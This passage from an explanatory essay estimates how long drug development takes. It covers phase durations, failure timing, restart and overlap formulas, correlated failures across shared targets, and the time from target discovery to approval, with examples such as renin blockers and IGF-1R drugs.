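Sertkaya and Berger put the average review at 16.2 months. This is longer than the FDA's target because it includes the time companies spend answering questions and amending applications. Adding this review time to the right-hand column gives 97 months, or 8.1 years, which is close to the medians for approved drugs. The left-hand column rises to 11 years.

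Trial phases overlap most for rare-disease drugs. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* cites figures of 5.4, 5.4 and 2.7 years for the three phases. These add up to 13.5 years, nearly twice the 7.2 years that the whole programme typically takes.

Wong and colleagues added up the trial lengths for each disease area and got 13.1 years for cancer, compared with 5.9 to 7.2 years for other areas. Smith and colleagues found a median of 8.1 years for approved cancer drugs. Cancer trials can stay open for years to follow patients, but a company may apply for approval well before they close, so adding up trial lengths can overstate the time a drug takes to reach approval.

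This overlap seems to contradict IQVIA's 17 months of gaps. A likely explanation is that a programme still counts as being in Phase II if a side study is running, even while it waits for its first Phase III trial to start. Measuring from the start of one phase to the start of the next avoids having to decide whether that time is a gap or an overlap.

### What lists of approved drugs leave out

The median duration for approved drugs shouldn't be used for every attempt. A candidate that fails in Phase I never reaches the two longest phases, so assigning it eight years would overstate its duration several times over.

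A list of approvals can also make success look faster than it is if researchers stop counting too early. Pammolli, Righetto and colleagues (2020), in *The endless frontier*, calculated phase lengths only from projects that moved on within four years, to compare decades fairly. They therefore count a programme that spent five years in Phase III before moving on as a failure in their attrition rates, and leave it out of their phase lengths. The average length of Phase III in DiMasi and colleagues' data is only a little below that four-year limit.

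One way around the problem is to pick drugs when they enter trials and follow them forward. *Patient Participation in Clinical Trials of Oncology Drugs and Biologics* did this for 120 cancer drugs, 13 of which had a first FDA approval within eight years. Several of the other 107 may have been approved later, because by Smith and colleagues' figures about half of successful cancer drugs take longer than eight years. Measuring only the 13 would give a typical time below eight years simply because the study stopped then.

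### How long a failing programme lasts

Citeline's *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (2026) counts 1,002 trials terminated in 2025, but it is much harder to find out how long the programmes behind them had been running. Companies often abandon a drug without announcing it, so researchers have to guess when the programme ended. Companies may not publish the data either. *Failure of Investigational Drugs in Late-Stage Clinical Development* found that most studies of drugs that failed late never appeared in a peer-reviewed journal.

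The best comparison comes from Wong and colleagues, who separated trials in programmes that advanced from trials in programmes that didn't. In Phase I, there was no significant difference between the two groups. In Phase II, trials in programmes that didn't advance ended 8.1 months sooner, and in Phase III they ended 3.2 months later. This pattern changed little over the period they studied.

Wong and colleagues don't explain the difference between the phases. Perhaps companies can stop a Phase II trial once early results look poor, while a Phase III trial more often has to run to its planned end to give an answer. An older analysis by Abrantes-Metz, Adams and Metz for the US Federal Trade Commission found that drugs that took longer were less likely to succeed, which fits the Phase III result better than the Phase II one.

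Combining these differences with DiMasi and colleagues' phase lengths gives a rough time for each kind of failure. The short estimate assumes that a failing programme stops around the point where a successful one would have moved on. The long estimate assumes that it continues until the last trial in the phase closes. Both estimates subtract 8.1 months from the Phase II length and add 3.2 months to the Phase III length.

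| Where the programme ends | Short estimate | Long estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
| Phase II | 3.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Phase III | 7.0 years | 8.2 years |
| Regulatory review | 8.1 years | 8.1 years |

A drug that fails in Phase III has therefore taken about as long as one that succeeds, but only a small minority of failures happen that late. With Chancellor's transition probabilities, under which more than half of failures happen in Phase I, the average failing programme lasts 2.7 to 3.6 years. With Wong and colleagues' path-by-path rates, more programmes reach the later phases before failing, and the average is 3.3 to 4.2 years. A reasonable middle estimate is about three and a half years, somewhat under half the time a successful programme takes.

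This estimate combines several datasets, and nobody seems to have measured the quantity directly. It could be too high if failing programmes run fewer trials in their last phase than successful ones. It could be too low if companies take a long time to abandon a programme after its last trial ends.

Research on multiple sclerosis seems to contradict it. *Which experimental factors govern successful animal-to-human translation in multiple sclerosis drug development* reports a median of 9 years from the first animal study to approval, and 11 years to failure in trials. The analysis of approvals covers only 22 drugs, and the analysis of failures only 19. More importantly, the method lengthens both medians. When it estimates the time to failure, it treats an approved drug as one that was no longer tracked and might still have failed later.

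Suppose that each year one in ten of the drugs still in trials fails and another one in ten wins approval. Half of the failures will have happened by the fourth year, but this method would put the median time to failure in the seventh. Barrenho and Miraldo (2018), in *R&D Success in Pharmaceutical Markets*, recommend instead a competing-risks model, which treats approval and failure as alternative outcomes. Multiple sclerosis drugs that fail may in fact take longer than those that succeed, but they probably don't take 11 years.

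There is better evidence that companies have become quicker to drop projects before human trials. Pammolli and colleagues found that about 70% of projects begun between 2000 and 2009 ended in the year they entered preclinical research, a larger share than in the 1990s. Dropping projects this early saves money and laboratory time, but it does not shorten a programme that fails in Phase II.

The retry time is the time from the start of a failed attempt to the start of the next one. If another candidate is ready, it can be as short as the failed programme itself, about three and a half years. If researchers have to begin again in the laboratory, Sertkaya and Berger estimate that they need another 31 months on average, which brings the retry time to about six years. The FDA's teaching case gives a range of three to six years for the same laboratory and animal work. With that estimate, the retry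 time could exceed nine years.

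## Calculating the expected time when each failure means starting again

If a developer has to start again after every failure, the likelihood of approval usually affects the expected wait more than the length of each attempt does, because it determines how many failures to expect.

### The serial formula

Let p be the likelihood of approval, S the average time for a success and F the average time for a failure. Let E be the expected wait, meaning the average over many searches of the same kind. The first attempt has a chance p of succeeding, which takes S years. Otherwise it fails after F years, and the developer is back at the start with the same expected wait still ahead. So:

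E = pS + (1 − p)(F + E)

Solving for E gives the serial restart formula:

E = S + F × (1 − p) ÷ p

The term (1 − p) ÷ p is the average number of failures before the first success. When one attempt in ten succeeds, it equals nine. If every attempt takes one year, the average wait is 1 + 9 = 10 years, as in the earlier example with one-year tests.

It is often easier to work with T, the average length of an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. Since T = pS + (1 − p)F, the formula becomes:

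E = T ÷ p

The same result applies to any search that may have to start again. *The Pólya and Sisyphus lattice random walks with resetting* (2021) uses it for a point that moves at random, where each run ends when the point either reaches a target or has to return to its start. The average time to reach the target is the average length of a run divided by the chance that a run reaches the target.

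The formula assumes that attempts are independent, that each has the same chance of success, that a new one begins as soon as the last has failed, and that the developer never gives up or runs out of money. In practice, developers may learn from a failure, which shortens the expected time, or may base several candidates on the same wrong theory, which lengthens it. Pauses between attempts can be counted as part of the time each failure takes. With p at 10%, a one-year pause after every failure adds nine years to the expected time.

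### A worked example

This example combines Chancellor's transition probabilities with the median trial lengths from Wong and colleagues, and assumes one year for regulatory review. Each phase adds to the average attempt only in proportion to the share of programmes that reach it:

| Stage | Length | Share of programmes reaching it | Years added to the average attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 1.6 years | 100% | 1.60 |
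| Phase II | 2.9 years | 47.3% | 1.37 |
| Phase III | 3.8 years | 13.2% | 0.50 |
| Regulatory review | 1.0 year | 7.3% | 0.07 |
| Total | 9.3 years | | 3.55 |

*Project portfolio planning in the pharmaceutical industry* (Wiklund, Ytterstad and Miller, 2025) uses the same shares to forecast how many projects a company will have in each phase. In its model, the chance that a project is still active falls in steps. When that chance is plotted against time, the area under the curve is the average length of an attempt.

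A success takes 9.3 years and an average attempt about 3.5. With p at 6.69%, the expected wait is:

E = 3.55 ÷ 0.0669 = 53 years

The first version of the formula gives the same answer. The average failure lasts 3.1 years, and there are 14 of them before the first success. Together, the failures take 44 years, and the success takes another 9.3.

The 53-year figure applies to a lone developer who tries candidates in sequence, not to the drug industry, where companies run many programmes at once. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* cites 1,120 programmes for Alzheimer's disease alone that began between 1995 and 2014. A lone developer would need about 4,000 years to get through that many one at a time.

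The time multiplier is 53 ÷ 9.3, or 5.7. Its inverse, about 18%, is the share of the total time that the developer spends on the candidate that works. *Restart could optimize the probability of success in a Bernoulli trial* (2017) gives a formula showing that this share is also the probability that the attempt under way at a random moment will succeed. This probability is higher than the 6.7% success rate per attempt because successful attempts last longer than failed ones.

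### Why dividing the full development time by the success rate is wrong

More than half of all failures happen in Phase I, after 1.6 years in this example. Dividing the length of a successful programme by the likelihood of approval therefore overestimates the expected time. That calculation gives 9.3 ÷ 0.0669, or about 140 years, which would be correct only if every failed candidate failed at the end of its regulatory review.

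Two developers with the same likelihood of approval can therefore face very different waits. Suppose both get 10% of their candidates through all three phases. One passes 25% of candidates in Phase I, 50% in Phase II and 80% in Phase III. The other passes 80%, 50% and 25%. With the trial lengths above, the first waits an average of 28 years for a candidate to pass Phase III, and the second waits 54.

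Late failures also cost more. In *A New Look at R&D Productivity*, Roland and Baker compare two imaginary companies that both get 10% of their drugs from Phase I to an application for approval. The company that loses more of its drugs late spends $3.5 billion per approval, compared with $2.9 billion for the one that loses more of them early.

### How much the inputs change the answer

The example assumes that a phase takes the same time whether the candidate passes or fails. Adjusting for the differences in length that Wong and colleagues found between trials in failed and successful programmes shortens the average attempt to 3.3 years and the expected wait to about 50 years. This adjustment may be too large, because the median lengths come from all trials, including those in failed programmes, so the 53-year estimate already reflects part of the difference.

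Adding up trial lengths is also a crude way to estimate how long a programme takes. The earlier estimates, based on the time between phase starts, were 8.1 years for a success and 2.7 to 3.6 years for a failure. They give an expected wait of 46 to 58 years, which agrees fairly well with the result from adding up trial lengths, even though the two methods use different data on length.

The assumed success rate makes a bigger difference. If a success takes 8 years and a failure takes 3.5, the expected wait is 54.5 years when the likelihood of approval is 7%, 39.5 years when it is 10%, and 29.5 years when it is 14%. Assuming that a success takes 10 years instead of 8 adds only two years to each figure, because there is only one success. An extra year per failure adds nine years when the likelihood of approval is 10%.

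The range is far wider for particular kinds of product. *Developing new health technologies for neglected diseases* sets out a cost model that assumes 22% of simple vaccine candidates entering Phase I get through Phase III. It assumes 1% for vaccines it classes as unprecedented, mainly because only one candidate in twenty passes Phase II. The three phases take 6.1 years for a successful simple vaccine and 9.2 for a successful unprecedented one. But if each failure means starting again, the expected wait, leaving out regulatory review, is 17 years for a simple vaccine and 394 for an unprecedented one. An average attempt lasts just under four years in both cases, so almost all of the difference comes from the number of failures.

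### How far back a restart goes

The 53-year estimate also depends on having another candidate ready for human trials whenever one fails. If the developer needs three years in the laboratory to make each new candidate, the average attempt lasts 6.5 years and the expected wait rises to about 98 years. A search takes 15 attempts on average, including the successful one, so the laboratory work adds about 45 years. Three years is reasonable because the neglected-disease model uses 2.3 to 3.4 years for preclinical work, depending on the kind of drug or vaccine.

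At the other extreme, the developer might have to repeat only the phase that failed. If every attempt at a given phase had the same chance of passing, the developer would spend an average of 3.4 years in Phase I, 10.4 in Phase II, 6.9 in Phase III and 1.1 in review, or 22 years in all.

| What the developer repeats after a failure | Time for a straight success | Expected wait | Time multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
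| Only the failed phase | 9.3 years | 22 years | 2.3 |
| All trials, with a new candidate ready | 9.3 years | 53 years | 5.7 |
| All trials, plus three years in the laboratory | 12.3 years | 98 years | 8.0 |

The 22-year figure is unrealistic for a drug that doesn't work, since a second trial will probably fail too. It fits better when the drug works but the company chose the wrong dose or the wrong patients. This happened with some of the applications that the FDA first rejected and later approved, where the companies could correct the problem without finding another drug.

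Published reasons for failure rarely show how far back a developer had to go, so it is hard to say which row is typical. A company that learns its drug target was wrong may have to go back further than any of the rows show.

### The spread around the average

A developer who plans for 53 years could easily be wrong by decades, because the number of attempts needed varies widely. It follows a geometric distribution, in which the chance of needing exactly n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ × p. The most likely number is one, with a probability of 6.7%, and each higher number is slightly less likely than the last. Ten attempts give an almost even chance of at least one success.

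To turn attempts into years, *First Passage Under Restart* (2016) describes a useful method. First toss a weighted coin to decide whether the attempt succeeds, then draw a length suited to that outcome. Repeating this until the first success gives one possible wait. For the worked example, the waits are spread out like this:

| Share of searches that have succeeded | Time since the first trial began |
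|---|---|
| 10% | 11 years |
| 25% | 20 years |
| 50% | 39 years |
| 75% | 71 years |
| 90% | 113 years |

The median is 14 years shorter than the average because a minority of very long searches pull the average up. About 37% of searches take longer than 53 years. The table treats the length of each phase as fixed, so the real spread would be somewhat wider.

Chance can also make a steady research effort look erratic. In *Simulating the drug discovery pipeline* (2012), Yu, who worked at the drug company Eisai, modelled laboratory projects that pass or fail each stage at random. Successful projects came in clusters, with unproductive periods between them. A few unproductive years are therefore weak evidence that a research group has become worse at its job.

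Under the formula's assumptions, past failures don't shorten the expected time to success. A developer whose tenth candidate has just failed still faces an expected wait of 53 years.

A long run of failures suggests that the goal is harder than average. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all goals have a 3% chance of success per attempt and the other half have 10.4%. The average is 6.7%, as before. If an average attempt takes 3.55 years for both kinds, the expected wait is 118 years for the hard goals and 34 for the easier ones. A developer that doesn't know which kind it has faces an expected wait of 76 years, compared with 53 if every goal had a 6.7% chance. After ten failures, there is a 69% chance that the goal is a hard one, and the expected remaining wait has risen to 92 years.

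Using an average success rate in the formula underestimates the average wait whenever goals differ in difficulty. The size of the error depends on how much the difficulty varies, which nobody knows at the start.

### The Paul model

*How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul and colleagues, 2010) presents the classic model of this kind. It links a company's output to its success rates, work in progress (the number of projects running at once) and cycle time (how long projects take). It also includes the cost of each project and the value of each new drug. *Time and Success Rate of Pharmaceutical R&D* (Kimmitt and Vieira, 2020) lists the model's pass rates and stage lengths, which came from 13 large companies and Eli Lilly's own records.

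Dividing one launch by each pass rate in turn, from the last stage back to the first, shows how many projects have to enter each stage. Multiplying those numbers by the stage lengths gives the years of project time behind each launch:

| Stage | Pass rate | Length in years | Projects entering per launch | Project-years per launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding compounds that act on the target | 80% | 1.0 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
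| Choosing the most promising compounds | 75% | 1.5 | 19.4 | 29.2 |
| Improving them (lead optimisation) | 85% | 2.0 | 14.6 | 29.2 |
| Preclinical testing | 69% | 1.0 | 12.4 | 12.4 |
| Phase I | 54% | 1.5 | 8.6 | 12.8 |
| Phase II | 34% | 2.5 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| Phase III | 70% | 2.5 | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| Submission to launch | 91% | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Total | 4.1% | 13.5 | | 125 |

A lone team that had to return to the first stage after every failure would therefore take an average of 125 years to launch a drug, compared with 13.5 years for a project that never failed. The team would spend about 95 of the 125 years on the stages before human trials. Those stages have better pass rates than Phase II, but far more projects go through them.

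From Phase I onwards, the model gives a serial wait of 30 years, compared with 53 in the worked example. The average attempt takes 3.5 years in both, so almost all of the difference comes from the likelihood of approval, which is 11.7% with Paul's inputs and 6.7% with Chancellor's.

The 98-year estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that three years of laboratory work always produce a candidate. In the Paul model, lead optimisation and preclinical testing together take three years, but only 59% of projects get through both. Including those failures raises the estimate to 126 years. If every restart went back to the first laboratory stage, the wait would be 219 years.

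With several projects running, the relationship between the model's main parts is:

launches per year = work in progress × p ÷ T

With one project at a time, this is the serial formula, one launch every T ÷ p years. T has to be the average duration of all projects, including the ones that fail, so here it is 5.1 years. Using the 13.5 years that a successful project takes would repeat the mistake behind the 140-year figure.

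The model's main purpose was to explain costs. *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Gassmann and Hinder, 2016) reports that the model put the cost of each launch at $873 million in direct spending, or about $1.8 billion after accounting for the years that money was tied up. Success rates were four of the six inputs that changed this total most, according to *Statistical NLP for Optimization of Clinical Trial Success Prediction in Pharmaceutical R&D* (2025).

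A company with 125 projects, spread across the stages in the proportions shown, could expect to launch one drug a year. But that rate covers all diseases, and perhaps only two or three of the projects are for a particular patient's disease. That patient's wait depends on how many projects for the disease are under way worldwide and how likely they are to fail for the same reason.

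## Adjusting for attempts that overlap, fail together or learn from each other

The 53-year estimate is for a lone developer who tests one candidate at a time. In practice, attempts at the same goal overlap, many rest on the same theory of the disease, and later ones can benefit from earlier results.

### Attempts that overlap

Suppose companies start programmes for the same goal at random times, r of them a year on average. Each has a chance p of approval, so the programmes that will eventually succeed start at a rate of r × p a year. The average wait until one of them starts is 1 ÷ (r × p) years, and that programme then needs another S years to reach approval:

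E = 1 ÷ (r × p) + S

The length of a failed programme, which largely determined the serial wait, no longer appears, because nobody waits for one programme to fail before starting the next. With p at 6.7% and S at 9.3 years, as in the worked example, the formula gives:

| Programmes started each year | Average number running at once | Expected wait | Time multiplier | Programmes started before the first approval |
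|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 24 years | 2.6 | 24 |
| 5 | 18 | 12 years | 1.3 | 61 |
| 20 | 71 | 10 years | 1.1 | 201 |

Even one start a year cuts the wait from 53 years to 24. Going from one to five saves another 12 years, but going from five to twenty saves only about two, because by then almost all of the wait is the time that the successful drug itself spends in development. (The true saving is slightly larger. Some programmes are faster than others, and when many are under way, the first approval tends to go to a fast one.)

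Running programmes in parallel shortens the delay but costs more. A serial search needs 15 programmes on average. With overlap, companies also start r × S more while the successful drug is going through its trials, which is why the last column grows so quickly. Conter and Ion base their simulations on average trial costs of about $25 million for Phase I, $59 million for Phase II and $255 million for Phase III, in 2013 dollars. With Chancellor's pass rates, an average programme costs about $87 million, since most never reach Phase III. Fifteen programmes would cost $1.3 billion, and 201 would cost about $17 billion if each continued until it failed or succeeded.

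The larger sum would eventually produce about 13 approvals, so the cost of each approval is the same. But patients waiting for a first treatment gain much less from the other 12, and the companies that make them have to share one market.

*Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* calculates how many programmes have to run in parallel to make at least one success likely. If each has a 2% chance, it takes 34 independent programmes for an even chance of at least one success and 114 for a 90% chance. The 2% is low because it covers laboratory and animal research as well as trials. About 4% of programmes that enter preclinical research produce a licensed drug, and the calculation halves this because a target that works typically has two licensed drugs. For programmes already in Phase I, which have a 6.7% chance each, a 90% chance of at least one success would take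 fewer than a third as many.

Both calculations depend on the word "independent", and they also assume that one value of p fits every goal.

### Goals that differ in difficulty

The earlier example used success rates of 10.4% for easier goals and 3% for harder ones, but a wider gap lengthens the average wait much more. Suppose half of all goals have a 12% chance of success per attempt and the other half have 1.4%. The average is still 6.7%, which suggests 15 attempts per success. But the easier goals take about 8 attempts on average and the harder ones 71, so the average across all goals is 40.

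If each attempt takes three and a half years, a serial search would last about 140 years on average instead of 53. The error shrinks when attempts overlap. With one start a year, the expected wait is 49 years instead of 24, and with twenty it is 11 instead of 10. Waits would still differ widely between patients, which the average doesn't show. With five starts a year, patients with an easier disease would wait 11 years and those with a harder one 24.

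A gap this wide is realistic. Cortellis, a commercial database, contains 22,587 drug projects from 1996 to 2016, including many that never reached human trials. For hepatitis C, 6 of 19 completed projects to block a viral protein called NS3 reached at least an application for approval, compared with 2 of 49 for another viral protein, NS5B. The rates differ nearly eightfold, even though drugs against either protein can treat the disease. One of the two NS5B successes was sofosbuvir, which transformed hepatitis C treatment.

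Drugs for high blood pressure show the same pattern. Several kinds have succeeded many times, but of 24 projects to block the enzyme renin, 23 failed and only one drug, aliskiren, reached the market. Most of the failed compounds had trouble with absorption or with how long they lasted in the body. The average success rate for a disease, or even for a proven target, can therefore differ greatly from a particular project's chance of success.

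### Attempts that share a theory

Correlated failure means that several attempts fail for one shared reason. Conter and Ion list three ways for a drug to fail: its target may not matter to the disease, the drug may not affect the target enough, or it may be too toxic. Failure to affect the target enough is usually particular to one drug, so chemists can try again with another. But if the target doesn't matter to the disease, every drug aimed at it will fail, however well made.

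Let w be the chance that a theory is right, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds if it is. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is then:

w × (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ)

However large n becomes, this never exceeds w. If w is 50% and q is 13.4%, each attempt has the familiar 6.7% chance of success. Forty attempts would have a 94% chance of at least one success if they were independent, but only 50% if they all relied on one theory. Dividing the same 40 attempts among several theories, each with an even chance of being right, changes the result:

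| How companies divide 40 attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| One theory | 50% |
| Two theories, 20 attempts each | 72% |
| Four theories, 10 attempts each | 85% |
| Eight theories, 5 attempts each | 91% |
| Forty theories, 1 attempt each | 94% |

The average number of successes is 2.7 in every row. When all the attempts rely on one theory, the successes come in clusters, so patients get either several drugs or none. For example, regulators approved four HIV drugs within months of each other, and all four block the same viral enzyme.

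In this example, a developer who makes one attempt at a time and never changes theory has an infinite expected wait, because half of all such searches never end. Changing theory after a run of failures makes the expected wait finite. If another theory with an even chance of being right is always available, a developer who switches after five failures needs 17 attempts on average to succeed, compared with 29 for one who switches after twenty.

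It is hard to measure how often real theories are right. *Improving the odds of drug development success through human genomics* estimates that about 7% of the pairings of target and disease that enter trials are correct. This is probably too pessimistic, because the calculation assumes that every trial failure is due to the choice of target. Many of the failures in Cortellis were on targets that work. Where at least one project had succeeded against a disease by acting on the body in a particular way, 37% of the completed projects that used the same approach had failed.

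### Why companies crowd together

A company has good reasons to choose the same target as its rivals, even when patients would be better off if it didn't. Arora, Hasan and Miles (2025) explain why in *If You Had One Shot*, using a model of two possible approaches to a problem. In their example, the first approach has a 50% chance of being viable and the second 40%, and an attempt at a viable approach succeeds half the time. Two attempts at the first approach have a 37.5% chance of producing at least one success, while one attempt at each has a 40% chance.

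So patients are better off if somebody tries the less promising approach. A company that can afford two attempts will try each approach once, since a second success would add little to its profits. Two companies with one attempt each will both choose the more promising approach, because it gives each a better chance of having a drug to sell.

Arora and colleagues tested the idea on 49,866 early drug projects that began between 1996 and 2023. The chance that at least one project reached Phase I was higher when companies were working on a wider variety of targets. The paper gives two figures for the rise associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in variety, 20 and 26 percentage points. This fits the model's prediction, though it is a correlation, and reaching Phase I is a long way from approval.

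Several other datasets suggest that crowding is common:

- According to L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?*, just 37 targets accounted for about a quarter of all drug–target pairs in development at the end of 2024. The number of new targets entering development each year had fallen from around 100 to 30 in a decade, while the number of drugs in development nearly doubled.
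- Vasan, Morselli Gysi and Barabási (2023), in *The clinical trials puzzle*, found that over 96% of trials involved targets that earlier trials had already tested. A protein that ten drugs already targeted had eight times the odds of attracting a new one, compared with a protein that none did.
- Conter and Ion found that the number of drugs per target among those starting Phase I rose from 1.04 in 1998 to 1.99 in 2023.

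The 96% overstates the problem. About half of the trials in Vasan and colleagues' count tested only drugs already on the market, and their list of targets includes proteins that drugs affect incidentally, such as the enzymes that break the drugs down. A previously tested target may also still be unproven. Conter and Ion report that 65% of the drugs in trials that began in 2023 had targets with no approved drug, up from 32% in 1993.

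Conter and Ion also measured how strongly the outcomes of drugs with the same target are correlated. A drug's chance of approval was 9.4 percentage points higher when the approval rate of the other drugs for its target was 10 points higher. That rate explained about a fifth of the variation in outcomes. Some of the correlation arises because companies copy drugs that work. At least nine cancer antibodies that act on the proteins PD-1 or PD-L1 won FDA approval after the first ones showed that the approach worked.

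Correlation matters much less to an investor who buys drugs from across the industry. In Conter and Ion's simulations, a single drug had a 79% chance of failing, but a random set of 20 had less than a 1% chance of producing no approvals, which is about what independent failures would give. A patient with a particular disease can't spread the risk like this. Twenty new programmes a year for that disease may provide only a few independent chances, so the overlap formula will give too short a wait if r counts every programme.

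The Cortellis records show how long companies persist with one idea. They cover 15,101 mechanism–indication pairs, each combining a way of acting on the body with a disease, such as blocking renin to treat high blood pressure. By 2016, 2,414 pairs had produced at least one success, 8,066 had produced only failures, and the other 4,621 had no completed projects.

Of the pairs with only failures, 193 had failed five or more times. They made up 2% of those pairs but accounted for 1,580 of the 11,153 failed projects, or 14%. One of them, drugs called ACAT inhibitors for clogged arteries, failed 28 times. Companies may have started many of these projects at about the same time, based on the same published evidence, before there were any results to learn from. But in 2016 companies still had 151 projects under way on mechanisms that had already failed at least five times in the same disease.

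Companies gave up on most other ideas after one failure. In 83% of the pairs with only failures, a single project had failed, and in nearly all of those nobody was trying again. One failure is only weak evidence against a theory. In the example above, it lowers the chance that the theory is right from 50% to 46%. Some of the abandoned ideas were probably never serious, since the records include laboratory projects, but others may have deserved a second attempt.

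### What later attempts learn

Vertex, the maker of elexacaftor, is the clearest example of a company getting faster with experience. Its first three cystic fibrosis treatments each took more than 2,000 days, while its fourth took 1,043, without accelerated approval. Brown and colleagues credit both the company's experience and a clearer idea of what the FDA would require. They also note that the recent cystic fibrosis drugs benefited from partnerships with patient foundations, which can provide tissue samples, data and funding.

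This kind of learning saves less time than it seems to. Vertex shortened a successful attempt by at least two and a half years, but a search includes only one success, so the same saving would reduce the 53-year serial wait to about 50. Vertex was also learning from drugs that had worked. The comparison covers only approved drugs, so it can't show whether the company learned as much from failed candidates.

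Learning that raises the chance of success saves far more. If the first attempt has a 6.7% chance and each failure adds one percentage point to the chance of the next, the average number of attempts falls from 15 to about 8, and the serial wait from 53 years to about 32. The one percentage point is an invented figure, and the real effect could be zero if a trial doesn't show why the drug failed.

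Companies also learn from each other's failures. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, followed drugs in Phase II between 1997 and 2014 to see how companies responded when a competitor dropped a project. If the competitor's drug used the same technology for the same disease, companies became more than twice as likely to stop their own project. If it used the same technology for a different disease, they became 18% more likely to stop. The failure of a different technology for the same disease had no effect on average, even though it left one fewer rival.

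Krieger estimates that without this learning, companies would have run 3.7% more Phase II research, at a cost of more than $2 billion. Stopping sooner directly shortens the wait for a drug when programmes run one after another. When they overlap, it mainly saves money, which companies can spend on starting other programmes. A company may also abandon a good drug because a rival's bad one failed.

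The more programmes overlap, the less developers can learn from one before starting the next. A developer who waits for each result before starting again can use all the earlier results, which isn't possible when twenty programmes start in the same year. Starting programmes a year or two apart is slower than starting them together but lets developers use some of those results, and it makes most sense when nobody has yet tested the theory.

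### Reading a record of failures

The number of failures alone rarely shows whether a theory is wrong. The 28 failures of ACAT inhibitors look worse than the 23 failures of renin blockers only because one renin blocker succeeded. If ACAT inhibitors worked but were as hard to make as renin blockers, with one success in 24 attempts, there would still be a 30% chance of 28 failures in a row.

The reasons and timing of the failures say more:

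| What the record shows | Likely explanation | How to adjust the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on many targets, for different reasons | Independent attempts with a low chance of success | Use the overlap formula as it stands |
| Several drugs acted on the same target as intended but didn't help patients | The theory is wrong | Count them as one failure, and ignore new attempts at that target |
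| Drugs failed because of poor absorption, side effects or the wrong dose | The target is difficult, and the theory may still be right | Use a lower success rate for that target |
| Later attempts get further or finish sooner | Developers are learning | Give recent attempts more weight |
| Projects stopped soon after a rival's failure or approval | Companies reacted to the same news | Don't count each one as a separate failure |

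The second and third rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a company can report "lack of effect" in either case. Distinguishing them requires evidence of whether the drug reached its target and had an effect there, which Pfizer's reviewers often found missing.

Many of the 47 failed NS5B projects ran at the same time, and companies may have dropped some because a competitor had already succeeded. The total therefore doesn't show how many failures patients waited through before a drug worked. An estimate of that wait should count only failures that began before the first success.

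Even a long and expensive record can leave room for disagreement. Jentzsch, Osipenko and colleagues (2023), in *Costs and Causes of Oncology Drug Attrition*, studied 16 cancer drugs that block a growth-signal receptor called IGF-1R. The drugs went through 183 trials with more than 12,000 patients, at an estimated cost of over $1.6 billion, and none won approval for cancer. Sixteen failures would not be unusual even for drugs with good targets. At Chancellor's 4.7% success rate for cancer, 16 independent programmes would all fail 46% of the time. (Companies tested the drugs in several cancers, so there were more than 16 programmes, but they were far from independent.)

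Conter and Ion treat the IGF-1R record as a sign that the theory was wrong. *The Role of the Insulin/IGF System in Cancer*, a review of the trials, reports that several experts disagreed. They argued that the trials hadn't used biological markers to pick the patients most likely to benefit or found the best drugs to combine with the new ones.

The animal research favours the first view. In half of the published animal data that Jentzsch and colleagues analysed, the drugs reduced tumour growth by less than 50%, so there were signs of a weak effect before the trials began. But a trial could test the experts' objection by giving one of these drugs only to patients with a suitable marker. If that trial also failed, it would be stronger evidence against the theory than another failure in unselected patients.

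## Checking the estimate against the histories of drug targets

The overlap formula gives an expected wait of 24 years if companies start one programme a year towards a goal, and 12 years if they start five. Checking those figures against history requires dates for both the first serious attempt and the first approval. The largest set of dates comes from researchers at Bentley University, but they count from the start of research on a target, which can be decades before anyone tries to make a drug.

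### From target to approval

McNamee, Walsh and Ledley (2017), in *Timelines of translational science*, took the 138 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2010 to 2014 and counted the scientific papers on each drug's target. Papers on a new subject tend to appear slowly at first, then multiply, then level off. The researchers fitted a curve of this shape to the running total of papers, N, in year t:

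log N = log L ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here L is the total at which the curve levels off, k is the growth rate and m is the middle year. Growth speeds up most sharply 1.32 ÷ k years before m, and McNamee and colleagues call this point the initiation point. Growth slows most sharply 1.32 ÷ k years after m, which they treat as the date when the field is mature.

Under the formula, a target that will eventually have 10,000 papers reaches the initiation point at about 7 papers and maturity at about 1,400. Timing therefore starts very early, and most of the papers are published after the field is classed as "mature".

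The curve fitted the targets of 102 drugs. The median time from the initiation point was 25 years to maturity, 28 years to the drug's first clinical trial and 36 years to approval. *Government as the First Investor in Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (Cleary, Jackson and Ledley, 2020) extended the work to drugs approved up to 2019 and reported a median of 44 years. *Modeling timelines for translational science in cancer; the impact of technological maturation* (McNamee and Ledley, 2017) reported an average of 44 years for cancer drugs.

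Other researchers start the clock later and get about half as long:

| Source | Drugs | Clock starts with | Time to approval or launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNamee and colleagues | 102 approved 2010–2014 | Rapid growth in papers on the target | Median 36 years |
| Cleary and colleagues | 232 approved 2010–2019 | Rapid growth in papers on the target | Median 44 years |
| Earlier analysis cited by McNamee and colleagues | First-in-class drugs approved 1999–2013 | Paper identifying the target or an early compound | Median 22 years |
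| Cockburn and Henderson | 17 high-impact drugs launched 1965–1992 | Key enabling discovery | Median 19 years, average 24 |

The last row comes from a table in Cockburn and Henderson (2001), *Publicly Funded Science and the Productivity of the Pharmaceutical Industry*, which lists 21 drugs and gives a delay for 17 of them. Later papers quote the typical delay as either 19 or 25 years, probably because one figure is a median and the other an average. The delays range from 7 to 67 years. The longest is for foscarnet, an antiviral drug that dates back to a discovery in 1924.

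The cancer drug bevacizumab took 59, 21 or 15 years to reach approval, depending on which discovery counts as the start. Researchers reported in 1945 that tumours stimulate the growth of blood vessels. They purified VEGF, a protein that tumours use to do this, in 1983, and cloned its gene in 1989. The FDA approved bevacizumab, which blocks VEGF, in 2004. McNamee and colleagues found that their initiation points came an average of 12 years before the starting papers in the earlier analysis.

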